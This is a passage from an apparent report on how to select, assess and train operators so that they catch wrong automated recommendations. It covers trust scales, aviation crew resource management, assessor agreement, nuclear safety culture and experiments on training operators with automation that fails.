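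The ten new items in the revision fell into two almost unrelated groups (r = 0.14), one about handing work over to automation and the other about monitoring it afterwards. People who thought monitoring was wasted effort said they would monitor less (r = −0.38), while scores on the 1993 scale were practically unrelated to intended monitoring (r = −0.08). The distinction between using a system and checking it is worth keeping, because a good operator does both. But intended monitoring was measured with another questionnaire, which asked, for example, how often people would monitor a self-driving car they were riding in. Someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time will probably say a few minutes later that they would seldom do it.

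Researchers have tested propensity-to-trust scales against behaviour more often, with conflicting results. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators a six-item scale, then had them do four simulated flying tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. Aviators who scored higher reported more trust in the system afterwards (p = 0.047), but neither the scale nor the later trust ratings predicted how long they used the automation (p above 0.48). When aviators felt busier, they more often followed the system's prompts to switch automation on.

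With 17 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, so this null result is weak evidence that no correlation exists. Ranes and colleagues also measured how much the aviators used the automation, not whether they caught its errors. The aviators used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate, which suggests that usage may be a poor measure of how well people judge a system.

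*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI either. But in a game where 55 people placed bets with a robot partner, a scale with items about "automated agents" predicted their bets, while the original version, with items about "technology", did not. If wording matters this much, the items in an air-defence questionnaire should be about classification software rather than machines in general.

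Two recent results bear on whether people's attitudes towards AI predict how often they follow its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had more favourable attitudes towards AI or if a correction took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI was wrong on an easy task, each extra point on a measure of beliefs about AI multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.07, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.35, which is consistent with no effect or a modest one. Both results can be right if attitudes matter slightly, but a slight effect is of limited use for choosing between individuals.

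The last two rows of the table belong to what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, the belief that automation works perfectly. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people used imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those who thought in all-or-none terms lost more trust after the aid made errors, while high expectations made no such difference. This scale could help identify people at risk of algorithm aversion. However, the study measured reported trust, and people may keep using a system even when they trust it less.

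The 475 online respondents also filled in this scale, and its two parts overlapped much more than they had in 2015, so it is unclear whether they measure different beliefs. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* presents a newer version with acceptable reliability. It predicted three outcomes about as well as the old one, all of them again self-reported: how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

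### Memory, attention, personality and experience

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. An operator needs it to compare a label with an altitude she read ten seconds earlier while listening to the radio. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* cites earlier work by the same researchers in which people with more working memory made better use of automation in a simulated air-defence task. But in another experiment, in which younger and older adults used an automated targeting aid, working memory did not predict complacency. Perhaps working memory helps an operator weigh the evidence she has collected but doesn't make her more likely to collect it.

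The genotype paper linked a gene that affects brain chemistry to how well 100 adults made decisions with imperfect advice. The researchers suspected that working memory explained the link but had no memory scores for these people. Links between single genes and behaviour found in samples of this size have often failed to replicate, so this one does not justify using the gene in hiring.

Attention may matter most when several things fail in succession. In an experiment, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions, which sometimes failed one after another. Some people dwelt on the first failure and reacted late to the second, which researchers call cognitive lock-up. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that this delay was correlated with people's working memory and their ability to sustain attention. Testing these abilities would suit a nuclear control room, where one fault can cause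 others, better than a job of approving targets one at a time. Responding late to a failure is also a different problem from believing a wrong recommendation.

Broad personality traits have been poor predictors of how people monitor and use automation. Singh et al. found that introversion and extraversion were unrelated to monitoring. People who felt more energetic detected more failures at first when the automation was steadily reliable, but how energetic someone feels depends partly on the day. The thesis *Can I get a second opinion?* tested many more measures on people doing a medical screening task, including the Big Five personality traits, risk-taking, self-confidence and desire for control. These characteristics predicted how much people said they trusted the automation but not whether they used it.

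Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, looks more promising. Psychologists measure it by asking people whether they enjoy hard problems. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises several studies in which people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to follow wrong AI recommendations. That outcome is relevant to selection, but an employer choosing a missile crew would also want to know whether such people still accept correct advice quickly when there is no time to think.

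Experience is the most obvious criterion for selecting operators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) discusses the theory of technology dominance in connection with pathology. The theory, proposed in 1998, holds that people with little experience of a task rely too heavily on automation. Dratsch's radiologists partly fitted this pattern, but the pilots in Mosier's 1998 study contradicted it.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. But several of the other studies had paid online workers to judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to take care, so the experts may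 have done better because they cared about the answer. An employer also can't use this comparison to predict which of two qualified radiologists is more likely to catch the software's mistakes.

### What armed forces and industries test

Recruits to the US armed forces take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which covers vocabulary, reading, mathematics, science, electronics, mechanics and fitting shapes together. The services combine the scores differently for different jobs. The Army also uses a personality test, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, in which recruits choose between paired statements about traits such as ambition, even temper and respect for rules.

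The US Air Force selects drone pilots partly on a score that combines a written test for officers, previous flying hours and the Test of Basic Aviation Skills. In the last of these, candidates follow moving targets with a stick and pedals, listen for particular numbers and work out directions from a map and a camera view. In some parts, they do several of these tasks at once.

Applicants for air traffic control jobs in the United States take tests of memory, spatial reasoning and logic. They also steer objects away from collisions on a screen and answer personality questions. Many European controllers take a similar set of tests, called FEAST, which also includes simulated radar work. American power companies test prospective plant operators on reading, mathematics, and mechanical and spatial reasoning.

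None of these batteries has a published score for willingness to challenge automation, and their published descriptions do not include a task in which software gives the candidate advice that is sometimes wrong. Other employers may have such a test, and some keep their tests confidential. The existing tests may still help indirectly, since someone who can handle several tasks at once has more attention to spare for a suspicious label. A preference for following rules might make a recruit reluctant to contradict the system, or more careful to carry out every required check.

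The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), which advised the US Army, considered whether tests for recruits should cover cognitive biases, such as fixing on the first number one hears or looking only for evidence that supports an existing belief. The committee thought these biases broadly relevant to military work and mentioned the Vincennes as a possible case. But it recommended basic research rather than a test for immediate use, because few studies had treated susceptibility to bias as a lasting difference between people, and nobody had solved the problems of measuring it.

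An experiment on anchoring shows one of those problems. Researchers asked some people whether the United Nations had more or fewer than 65 African members, and others whether it had more or fewer than 12. When both groups then estimated the actual number, the first group's average was 45.2 and the second's was 14.4. The difference shows that the number in the question affected people's estimates, but not how susceptible any one person was. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask the same person both versions, and the first answer would influence the second. Automation bias is easier to measure in an individual, because an assessor can give the same person correct advice about one aircraft and incorrect advice about another.

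General aptitude scores do not reliably predict susceptibility to bias. The National Research Council cites a 1998 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West in which performance on about half of 28 bias tasks, including anchoring, was unrelated to general cognitive ability. The council's committee suggested building a set of bias tests and comparing them with the existing aptitude battery and with measures of memory and attention. It also noted that the case for selection depends on training. An employer might reject the most susceptible applicants for some jobs if susceptibility is a lasting habit, but would have less reason to reject anyone if a course could easily reduce it. In 2015 the committee thought far too little was known about such courses to decide.

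### How many better operators a weak test finds

Suppose 100 people apply for 30 posts, and the employer would be happy with any applicant who is in the top half at catching errors. Hiring at random would fill about 15 posts from that half. Hiring the 30 people with the best scores on a questionnaire that correlates 0.2 with catching errors would fill about 18, assuming that scores and ability are normally distributed. The employer would then turn away about 32 people from the top half. Using a test with a correlation of 0.5 instead would fill about 22 posts from the top half.

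The gain looks even smaller when measured in errors caught. If applicants would catch 70% of wrong recommendations on average, with the same 15-point standard deviation as before, the 30 people chosen by the questionnaire would catch about 73.5%. If the employer had to fill 80 posts from the same 100 applicants, it could reject only 20, and the people hired would catch about 71%.

Even so, an extra 3.5 percentage points might be useful to an airport that screens millions of bags, since the questionnaire takes each applicant only five minutes. That depends on whether the questionnaire picks out people who are better at telling good advice from bad, or merely people who reject advice more readily, whether or not it is good.

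Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong and unselected operators reject 6% of correct recommendations. If selected operators catch 73.5% of errors only because they have a lower threshold for overriding, they will reject about 7.3% of correct recommendations. Per 100 recommendations, they will catch about 0.35 more errors and reject 1.2 more correct recommendations. Selecting them is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does at least three and a half times as much harm as a wrong override. It probably does for a baggage screener, but a missile crew facing a ballistic attack would do better without the questionnaire. An employer cannot tell whether selection would help if the validation study recorded only how many errors people caught.

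The trust and complacency scales seem especially likely to have this fault, because a low score on most of them indicates a low opinion of automation. Their statements don't test whether someone can recognise a false track. People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed already took too little good advice, so choosing the most distrustful applicants could make that problem worse.

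### Faking, fatigue and unequal pass rates

An applicant for a job monitoring automation can guess how to answer a statement that monitoring is wasted effort. The 475 online respondents to the 2019 revision had no job at stake, yet their agreement that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance averaged about 4 on the five-point scale. Real applicants would presumably bunch even closer to the top, leaving the employer little basis for choosing between them. Paired statements, like those in the Army's personality test, make faking harder because both can sound equally good. But to pair statements sensibly, test designers need to know which answer predicts better judgement.

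A test on one day may also fail to capture a person's tendency to miss errors, because that tendency may vary too much from hour to hour. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. The automation resolved 24 conflicts between aircraft and missed six others, which the students had to resolve themselves. The students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation every three minutes.

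Students who trusted the automation more than their peers did were no better or worse at resolving the missed conflicts. Students resolved fewer when they were more tired than their peers or more tired than usual, and after their workload had risen above their own average. Managers can reduce fatigue and workload by changing the roster, whoever the employer has hired.

Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had made people slower to respond. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research because of such inconsistencies. The results make it less plausible that a single trust score taken at application will predict performance on a night shift a year later. They don't show that trust as a trait is useless, because they come from ratings made during the task, not personality scores.

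Aptitude tests raise a problem of fairness that a questionnaire may avoid. If two groups of applicants differ by half a standard deviation on a memory test, a pass mark that admits 30% of the higher-scoring group will admit only about 15% of the other, or about half the rate. US federal guidelines from 1978 set a rule of thumb that a pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate suggests adverse impact, meaning that a test disproportionately excludes a group.

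An employer can defend a working memory test if its scores predict performance well enough, but the evidence that they do is too mixed. Older people tend to score lower on memory tests, yet in the targeting experiment they were no more complacent than younger people. Requiring a minimum score could therefore exclude older applicants without improving how well operators check automated recommendations.

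A work sample, in which the applicant does part of the job, avoids some of these problems. A session with planted errors is one example, and an applicant can't fake the ability to recognise a false track. If the assessor also scores responses to correct advice, applicants who habitually reject advice do badly. Applicants may still be more careful during the test than they will be after months in the job, and pass rates can also differ between groups.

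Most recruits have never seen a missile console, so an employer has two ways to use such a test. It could give the test at the end of basic training and use the results to decide who supervises the software and who does other work. Or it could give untrained applicants a simple task with an imperfect aid. Test batteries for air traffic controllers already include screen tasks, and a designer could add an imperfect aid to one of them. Such a test would need its own validation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, the employer would have to follow up about 85 people, preferably hired without using their scores. Each person would also have to face enough planted errors to produce a dependable result.

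## Assessing whether people speak up in a crew

An operator who rejects all of the software's wrong labels when working alone at a simulator may still say nothing in a real command post. If her commander has already accepted a label, she has to contradict both the software and him. His agreement also gives her a sensible reason to doubt herself, because he may know something she doesn't. The captain of USS Sides kept his doubts about Vincennes's target to himself because he thought Vincennes might know something he didn't. An assessor therefore has to test both whether people have doubts and whether they voice them.

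### United 173

Airlines have decades of experience with this problem, and much of their approach goes back to one accident. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump and some of the indicator lights failed to come on. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers. After about an hour the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) reproduces what the crew said.

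The aircraft started circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for about an hour. About 26 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked what the fuel gauge showed, and the captain answered 5,000 pounds, which was enough for 23 minutes. The captain then asked the flight engineer for landing figures based on another 15 minutes in the air. The flight engineer objected that this would leave them low on fuel, but supplied the figures anyway. He later reported 3,000 pounds, and the captain sent him to look at the cabin. When he returned, he said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain replied "Okay" and began to discuss what to do if the gear collapsed on landing.

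The first officer did not say directly that they should land until an engine had failed. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, for not monitoring the fuel and not responding properly to what his crew told him. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully understood how little fuel was left or not got their concern across. Nobody told the captain when the fuel would run out until it was too late. The recording doesn't show whether the flight engineer had worked out the time and kept it to himself, or had never calculated it.

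United's operations manual already required crew members to tell the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. That written duty had not been enough, and the NTSB proposed assertiveness training for all airline cockpit and cabin crews.

### Crew resource management

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Accident Board Recommendations* records the NTSB's formal proposal that FAA inspectors urge airlines to teach captains "participative management" and the rest of the crew assertiveness. The NTSB therefore treated the captain's listening as half of the problem.

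NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and John Lauber, a NASA psychologist, coined the term "cockpit resource management". United started the first comprehensive course in 1981. Airlines later changed "cockpit" to "crew" to include people outside the cockpit, and by the 1990s crew resource management (CRM) was standard around the world. The first courses focused on individual psychology and later ones on how groups work. Current courses assume that everyone makes mistakes and teach crews to catch them early. Most aviation regulators now require CRM training for commercial pilots, and armed forces, shipping companies, fire services and hospitals have adapted it.

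### Raising a doubt in steps

Many CRM courses teach graded assertiveness, in which a junior person starts with a question and becomes more direct if it has no effect. One common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency.

Suppose software labels a track an anti-radiation missile. The commander has accepted the label and is about to order the engagement. With 45 seconds left, the operator sees that the track is flying at 380 knots, which suggests an aircraft. The wording below is only an illustration.

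| Step | What the operator says or does | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "What speed do you have for track 14?" | He doesn't look |
| Alert | "It's doing 380 knots. That's slow for a missile." | He acknowledges this but changes nothing |
| Challenge | "I think it's friendly. Hold fire while I repeat the IFF query." | He goes ahead without giving a reason |
| Emergency | Announces that she is holding fire on track 14, and does so | |

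The probe draws the commander's attention to the speed. The alert adds why it matters, and the challenge adds a conclusion and a proposed action. On United 173 the first officer mostly probed. The flight engineer gave an alert but never challenged the captain by telling him to turn towards the airport.

At five seconds a step, the sequence takes 20 seconds. If only ten seconds were left, the operator would have to begin with the challenge. An assessor should not mark a candidate down for skipping the polite steps when there is no time for them.

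The last step also depends on what the organisation allows. A unit might let any operator hold fire, since the crew can still engage a few seconds later, but letting any operator fire against the commander's orders would be much riskier. If the commander is ignoring a correct warning of a ballistic missile, the operator can use the same steps to press him to engage, though she may not be allowed to go further than challenging him. If she instead doubts a warning and he answers with good evidence, such as a neighbouring unit's track of the launch, she should drop the objection and help.

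### Watching a crew at work

Airlines assess crews in simulator sessions run as complete flights, a method called line-oriented flight training. The crew plans the trip, flies it and handles ordinary radio traffic without interruption from the instructor. The length matters because doubts often arise while people are busy with something else. United's crew lost track of the fuel during an hour spent on the landing gear. A five-minute exercise about fuel wouldn't test for that lapse, because the crew would already know what to watch.

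Assessors rate what they see against behavioural markers, which are descriptions of observable acts that count as good or bad practice. *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills* (O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues, 2002) describes and tests NOTECHS, short for non-technical skills, a system that European aviation authorities sponsored. Its four categories are co-operation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision making. The designers did not make communication a separate category because assessors judge all four by what pilots say and do. The assessor rates each pilot separately, from "very poor" to "very good", and then passes or fails them. A pilot fails only if their behaviour endangered the flight or could have.

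Another approach, developed for US military helicopter crews in 1994, ties the markers to scripted events. The designers list the acceptable responses to each event before the session, and the assessor records whether each one occurs. The method suits planted errors. An air-defence assessor could write down in advance "tells the commander the track's speed" and "asks for a second IFF query", and would then have little to interpret. The method may miss a good response that the designers did not list.

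Markers also have to fit the job. *The development of the helicopter non-technical skills (HeliNOTS) behavioural marker systems* (2023) used nine discussion groups with 20 experts from search and rescue and offshore transport to find markers for each role on board. A missile unit would need separate markers for commanders, such as asking whether anyone has doubts before ordering a shot.

The third method is to observe normal operations. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit of an ordinary flight and records hazards, mistakes and how the crew dealt with them. Airlines use the results to assess training and procedures rather than individual pilots. An observer may watch many flights without seeing a serious dispute, but will see how first officers react when a captain misses a checklist item, and how captains respond to being corrected.

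### How well assessors agree

O'Connor and colleagues had 105 instructors from 14 European airlines watch eight short films of crews in a Boeing 757 simulator and rate both pilots with NOTECHS. The instructors had three hours' training in the method, and only 31% had assessed such skills before. The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected from random ratings)

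The index of agreement between instructors is 1 when they all give the same rating and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. It averaged about 0.76 across the four categories. Random ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of 2, so the instructors' ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. Their pass or fail verdicts matched the reference verdict of experienced training captains in about 83% of cases.

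The averages hide a disagreement over how to judge a first officer who gives in to the captain. In one film, the captain persuades the first officer to land with an illegally strong tailwind for commercial reasons. Under the reference verdict, the captain failed and the first officer passed, but 46% of the instructors failed the first officer, and r_wg for that judgment is practically zero. The instructors agreed much better about two other first officers with bad captains. One gave good advice after an engine fire, but the captain rejected it. The other took control to avoid hitting a mountain. For those films, the instructors generally matched the reference verdicts 83% to 95% of the time.

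So assessors recognised objections but disagreed about how hard a junior pilot should resist before giving way. The two groups of training captains who set the reference verdicts, from British Airways and Lufthansa, also disagreed about this first officer. O'Connor and colleagues expected longer training to improve reliability, but it can help only if the organisation has decided what it wants, for example that a first officer must say "I won't accept this approach" and not merely "Are you sure?"

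The instructors also rated skills that the films didn't show. In three cases, the experts judged that a film gave no opportunity to observe a pilot's decision making, but only 14% to 22% of instructors left the rating blank. An assessor who does this in an air-defence session might mark a silent operator low for assertiveness when she had nothing to object to.

Healthcare has had similar difficulties. *Beyond reliability*, a 2024 study of ratings of pharmacists' behaviour, describes agreement between raters in healthcare as generally poor and their training as variable. It also notes that an agreement figure describes the rating tool and doesn't show which assessors are competent. The study therefore compared each assessor with an expert and checked whether the assessor could rank performances correctly. An employer could test its own assessors this way with a few recorded sessions before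 using their ratings in career decisions.

### A scale for detecting, voicing and resolving

A single mark for "assertiveness" would not distinguish an operator who missed an error from one who noticed it and kept quiet. The example scale below separates the two, but nobody has validated it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting** | Opens no relevant readout | Opens one but misses the conflict with the label | Notices the conflict too late to check it | Notices it in time to check |
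| **Voicing** | Says nothing | Hints, or asks without saying why | States the doubt and the evidence once | Also says what should happen, and repeats it if nobody responds |
| **Resolving** | Drops the doubt unanswered, or keeps objecting after good evidence has settled it | Accepts reassurance that contains no new evidence | Gets an answer from evidence, but too late to affect the decision | Gets an answer from evidence in time and supports the decision that follows |

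The assessor should fill in the first row mainly from the console log and a debrief, because an operator who says nothing may still have noticed a great deal. If the operator noticed no conflict, the assessor should mark the other two rows "not observed". The assessor can still test those two rows by giving the operator a reason for doubt, for instance by having a neighbouring unit radio her that its radar shows nothing there.

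On this scale, United's flight engineer might earn a 3 for voicing, because he objected to another 15 minutes, and a 1 for resolving, because he then produced the figures and let the matter go. Two assessors might still disagree about the 3, since he objected without saying when the engines would stop. They should rate the recording separately before comparing notes, and the unit should report how often their ratings differ by more than a point.

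### The questioning attitude in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry treats speaking up as a property of a whole workplace. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists eight principles that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) published in 2004. The sixth is "A questioning attitude is cultivated." In its 2011 policy statement on safety culture, the NRC described this attitude as avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies that could lead to error.

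An industry guideline, *Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, gives a plant's managers the main responsibility for assessing its culture. They draw on records of problems and repairs, inspections, audits, workers' concerns and culture assessments. The NRC's inspectors also look at the plant's culture. When they find a deficiency, they can label it with an underlying weakness, and four or more findings with the same label within 12 months can count as a theme that the plant has to address.

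In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) examined whether such ratings predict performance. They surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites in the summer of 2010. Six questions measured questioning attitude, for example by asking whether personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with 11 performance measures for that year and the next.

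| Measure | Correlation with questioning attitude, 2010 | The same, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the NRC | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Findings that inspectors linked to underlying weaknesses | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.28 | −0.19 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.19 | −0.29 |

All the correlations have the expected sign, and six of the 11 for the following year were statistically significant. The correlations are modest. With 63 sites, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.30 runs from about −0.51 to −0.06. The correlation with human error the following year could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.06.

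Some of the measures are also less independent than they look. Inspectors who think a plant has a poor culture may attribute more of their findings there to culture. Staff may take few concerns to the NRC because their plant is safe or because it settles concerns internally. Unplanned shutdowns are better evidence because they are less ambiguous, but good management might produce both favourable survey answers and a reliable reactor. The researchers worked for the NRC and INPO, which had an interest in showing that their idea of safety culture was useful, but the researchers published the weak correlations as well as the strong ones.

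A plant cannot use these scores to choose control-room staff. An average of 46 people answered at each site, and about 16% of all respondents worked in operations, or roughly seven per site. Respondents were also describing their colleagues in general. The scores give some indication of where questioning is normal, but they can't identify which operator would challenge a faulty alarm display.

### Whether crew training works

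The evidence that crew resource management (CRM) courses change attitudes is stronger than the evidence that they change behavior, and the evidence that they reduce crashes is weaker still. A 2001 review by Eduardo Salas and colleagues covered 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them (the review counted changes in attitude as learning) and behaved more as the instructors wanted. The reviewers could not tell whether the training had made flying safer.

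Attitudes are the easiest to change and fake, since after a two-day course everyone knows the right answer when asked whether a first officer should question a captain. Behaviour in a simulator is better evidence, although the crew knows it is being assessed. One airline reportedly had 62% fewer badly controlled approaches on ordinary flights after it used observers' findings to change its practices in the late 1990s. Without a comparison airline, it is hard to know how much of the drop was due to those changes, and a good approach depends on flying skill as well as frank conversation.

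Recordings from real accidents show how people behave when their lives are at stake. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 remarks by flight crews in transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone in the crew raised a hazard in all but two accidents. These remarks made up 14% of the conversation on average.

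This finding is consistent with the NTSB's complaint about United 173, because Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a danger, however indirect, so a hint about fuel counted as much as a demand to land. But it makes it unlikely that most of these crews crashed because nobody spoke up. Some spoke too late, and others had a problem that talking couldn't fix, such as ice in both engines. In 33 accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings. One flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew looked for a light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled.

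The researchers scored each response to a warning as −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. Junior crew members raised fewer hazards in accidents where the responses were worse, though the quality of responses explained only about 4% of the variation. The scale is awkward to reuse because a captain who says "Okay" and does nothing scores 1, and one who disagrees and gives a sound reason scores lower than one who doesn't answer. The captain of the Vincennes would probably have scored well for raising a hand when an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial.

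Noort and colleagues also compared accidents before and after 1981, when CRM courses began. Crews raised hazards less often in the later accidents, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The training could still have worked, because the recordings come only from flights that crashed. Suppose crews speak up in 600 of 1,000 dangerous situations, captains respond in a way that prevents a crash in half of those 600, and the 400 silent crews all crash. Then 300 of the 700 crash recordings, or 43%, include a warning. If captains learn to listen and prevent 80% of the crashes they are warned about, the figure drops to 120 of 520, or 23%, even though crews speak up as often as before.

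The paper does report that crews listened better after 1981, and that they listened better to captains than to their juniors. However, the printed statistics for both results are inconsistent. For the captains' result, an F value of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.25, not the printed 0.002. These may be misprints, but until someone checks them against the data, the results are weak support for CRM. The paper also found changes over time only in airlines from countries where people are less accepting of steep hierarchies, so a course that works in one air force may not work in another.

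CRM courses have not been proven to reduce accidents. Captain Al Haynes credited CRM with saving many lives when United 232 crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989, and he may well have been right. But airlines adopted the courses while also acquiring better aircraft and warning systems, so a fall in accidents over that period can't be credited to any one of these changes.

### Objecting to a machine

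None of these studies measured whether crew training makes people better at catching a wrong automated recommendation. There are reasons to expect only part of that training to carry over to this task.

A captain who is challenged can look at the gauge, explain his reasoning and change his mind. Classification software will usually keep showing the same label whatever the operator says to her colleagues, so she has to challenge it by checking the label against other information. Doing so doesn't risk offending a superior. Assertiveness training deals with the awkwardness of contradicting a commander, so it will help an operator who already doubts the label and needs her commander to act on that doubt, but it won't make her doubt the label in the first place.

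CRM also relies on a second person to provide an independent check. Two people who read the same label on two screens have only one source, and Skitka's colleagues found that two-pilot crews made automation errors too. An assessor should therefore credit a doubt or reassurance only when it rests on separate evidence, such as a repeated IFF query or another unit's radar. Several people in the Vincennes crew spoke up, but they reported a descent that was not happening, and more assertive reports would have made things worse.

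The habit of stating the evidence and who will check it should transfer well. If the tactical director in 2003 had said aloud that he wanted the launchers ready but did not intend to fire, someone might have pointed out that the batteries were in automatic mode.

### Rehearsed dissent

If the commander in a scripted exercise is always wrong, candidates soon discover that they can get full marks by going through the four steps every time he agrees with the software, without looking at the track. Such a test rewards candidates for objecting whether or not they have a reason to, and a crew that learned to do this would delay correct engagements in combat.

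The remedy is the same as for planted errors. In about half of the disputes, the software and the commander should be right, and the commander should be able to show why if the candidate asks. One question about a correct label should not lower her score, provided there is time for it. Continuing to object after the second radar has confirmed the missile should lower her score as much as giving in to a bare "trust me" when the label is wrong. The assessor can then compare how often she keeps objecting when the label is wrong and when it is right, as with overrides of wrong and right advice.

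The actor who plays the commander needs rules too. If he gives way as soon as he hears "I'm concerned", candidates will learn that the phrase works. He should give way only when the candidate produces evidence. In some sessions he should refuse even then, so that the assessor can see whether she takes the last step her authority allows. Different actors should play the commander, since some people are easier to contradict than others.

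Candidates will still know they are in an exercise where somebody expects them to speak. A supervisor can therefore also observe ordinary shifts and note whether the people who argued well in the simulator query small errors on a quiet night, such as a wrong grid reference or a skipped readback. If they never do, their simulator scores probably overstate how readily they speak up.

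## What training changes

Teaching operators when to doubt the software may reduce their errors without preventing them entirely. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. But in experiments that Manzey's own group in Berlin published in 2008 and 2010, people who had seen the software fail were less than a quarter as likely to be caught out by a similar failure later as people who had only heard that it could fail. People seem to have become more alert only to the kind of failure they had already met.

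### Warnings, orders and accountability

The cheapest method is to warn operators that the aid can fail, which should prompt them to check their other instruments. A warning alone does little. Students in Skitka's study were told at the start that their aid could fail, but they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions.

A fuller explanation helped somewhat. In her second experiment, published by her group in 2000, students who had learned about commission and omission errors made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. Perhaps trainees remember the lesson when they see a wrong instruction on the screen, but have nothing to react to when an alert is missing.

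In the same experiment, neither an order to verify nor a written reminder made a reliable difference. Such an order doesn't identify which readout would expose an error, and a reminder that appears with every instruction, right or wrong, is easy to ignore.

Accountability is supposed to work by making people expect to justify their decisions. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots in Mosier's earlier study. Pilots may already feel responsible for the aircraft, in which case making them accountable in an experiment would add little. An employer who tries accountability should make operators answer for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice,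 because otherwise the safest course for them is to reject anything doubtful.

Feedback on each decision has produced a larger change. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback and pay for correct answers rejected about twice as much of the chatbot's wrong advice as the control group, but no more of its right advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show how much of this effect came from feedback and how much from pay. Nor did anyone test them again after the feedback and payments had stopped, as they would for an operator who has finished a course.

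### Letting trainees see the software fail

The Berlin experiments used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits by itself. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log records which readings each operator checked.

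Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 engineering students and later excluded one for ignoring the procedure. On the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly during practice for half the students, but for the other half it raised no alarm for two faults out of ten. After each 20-minute session, the experimenter told this second group how well they had detected faults.

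Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alerts during practice. With about 11 people in each group, those percentages probably represent eight students and two students.

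By the thirteenth fault the groups were nearly level, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard the warning had by then experienced a missed alert themselves, and they seem to have learned as much from it as the others had from the practice session. The benefit of the training was that students experienced their first failure when it could do no harm.

The training did not make students less likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, in almost equal numbers from each group. Students who had practised with missed alerts looked at more readings while the aid was silent (about 19 a minute against 14), but once it had named a fault, they checked the diagnosis no more thoroughly than the others did. On average, both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis.

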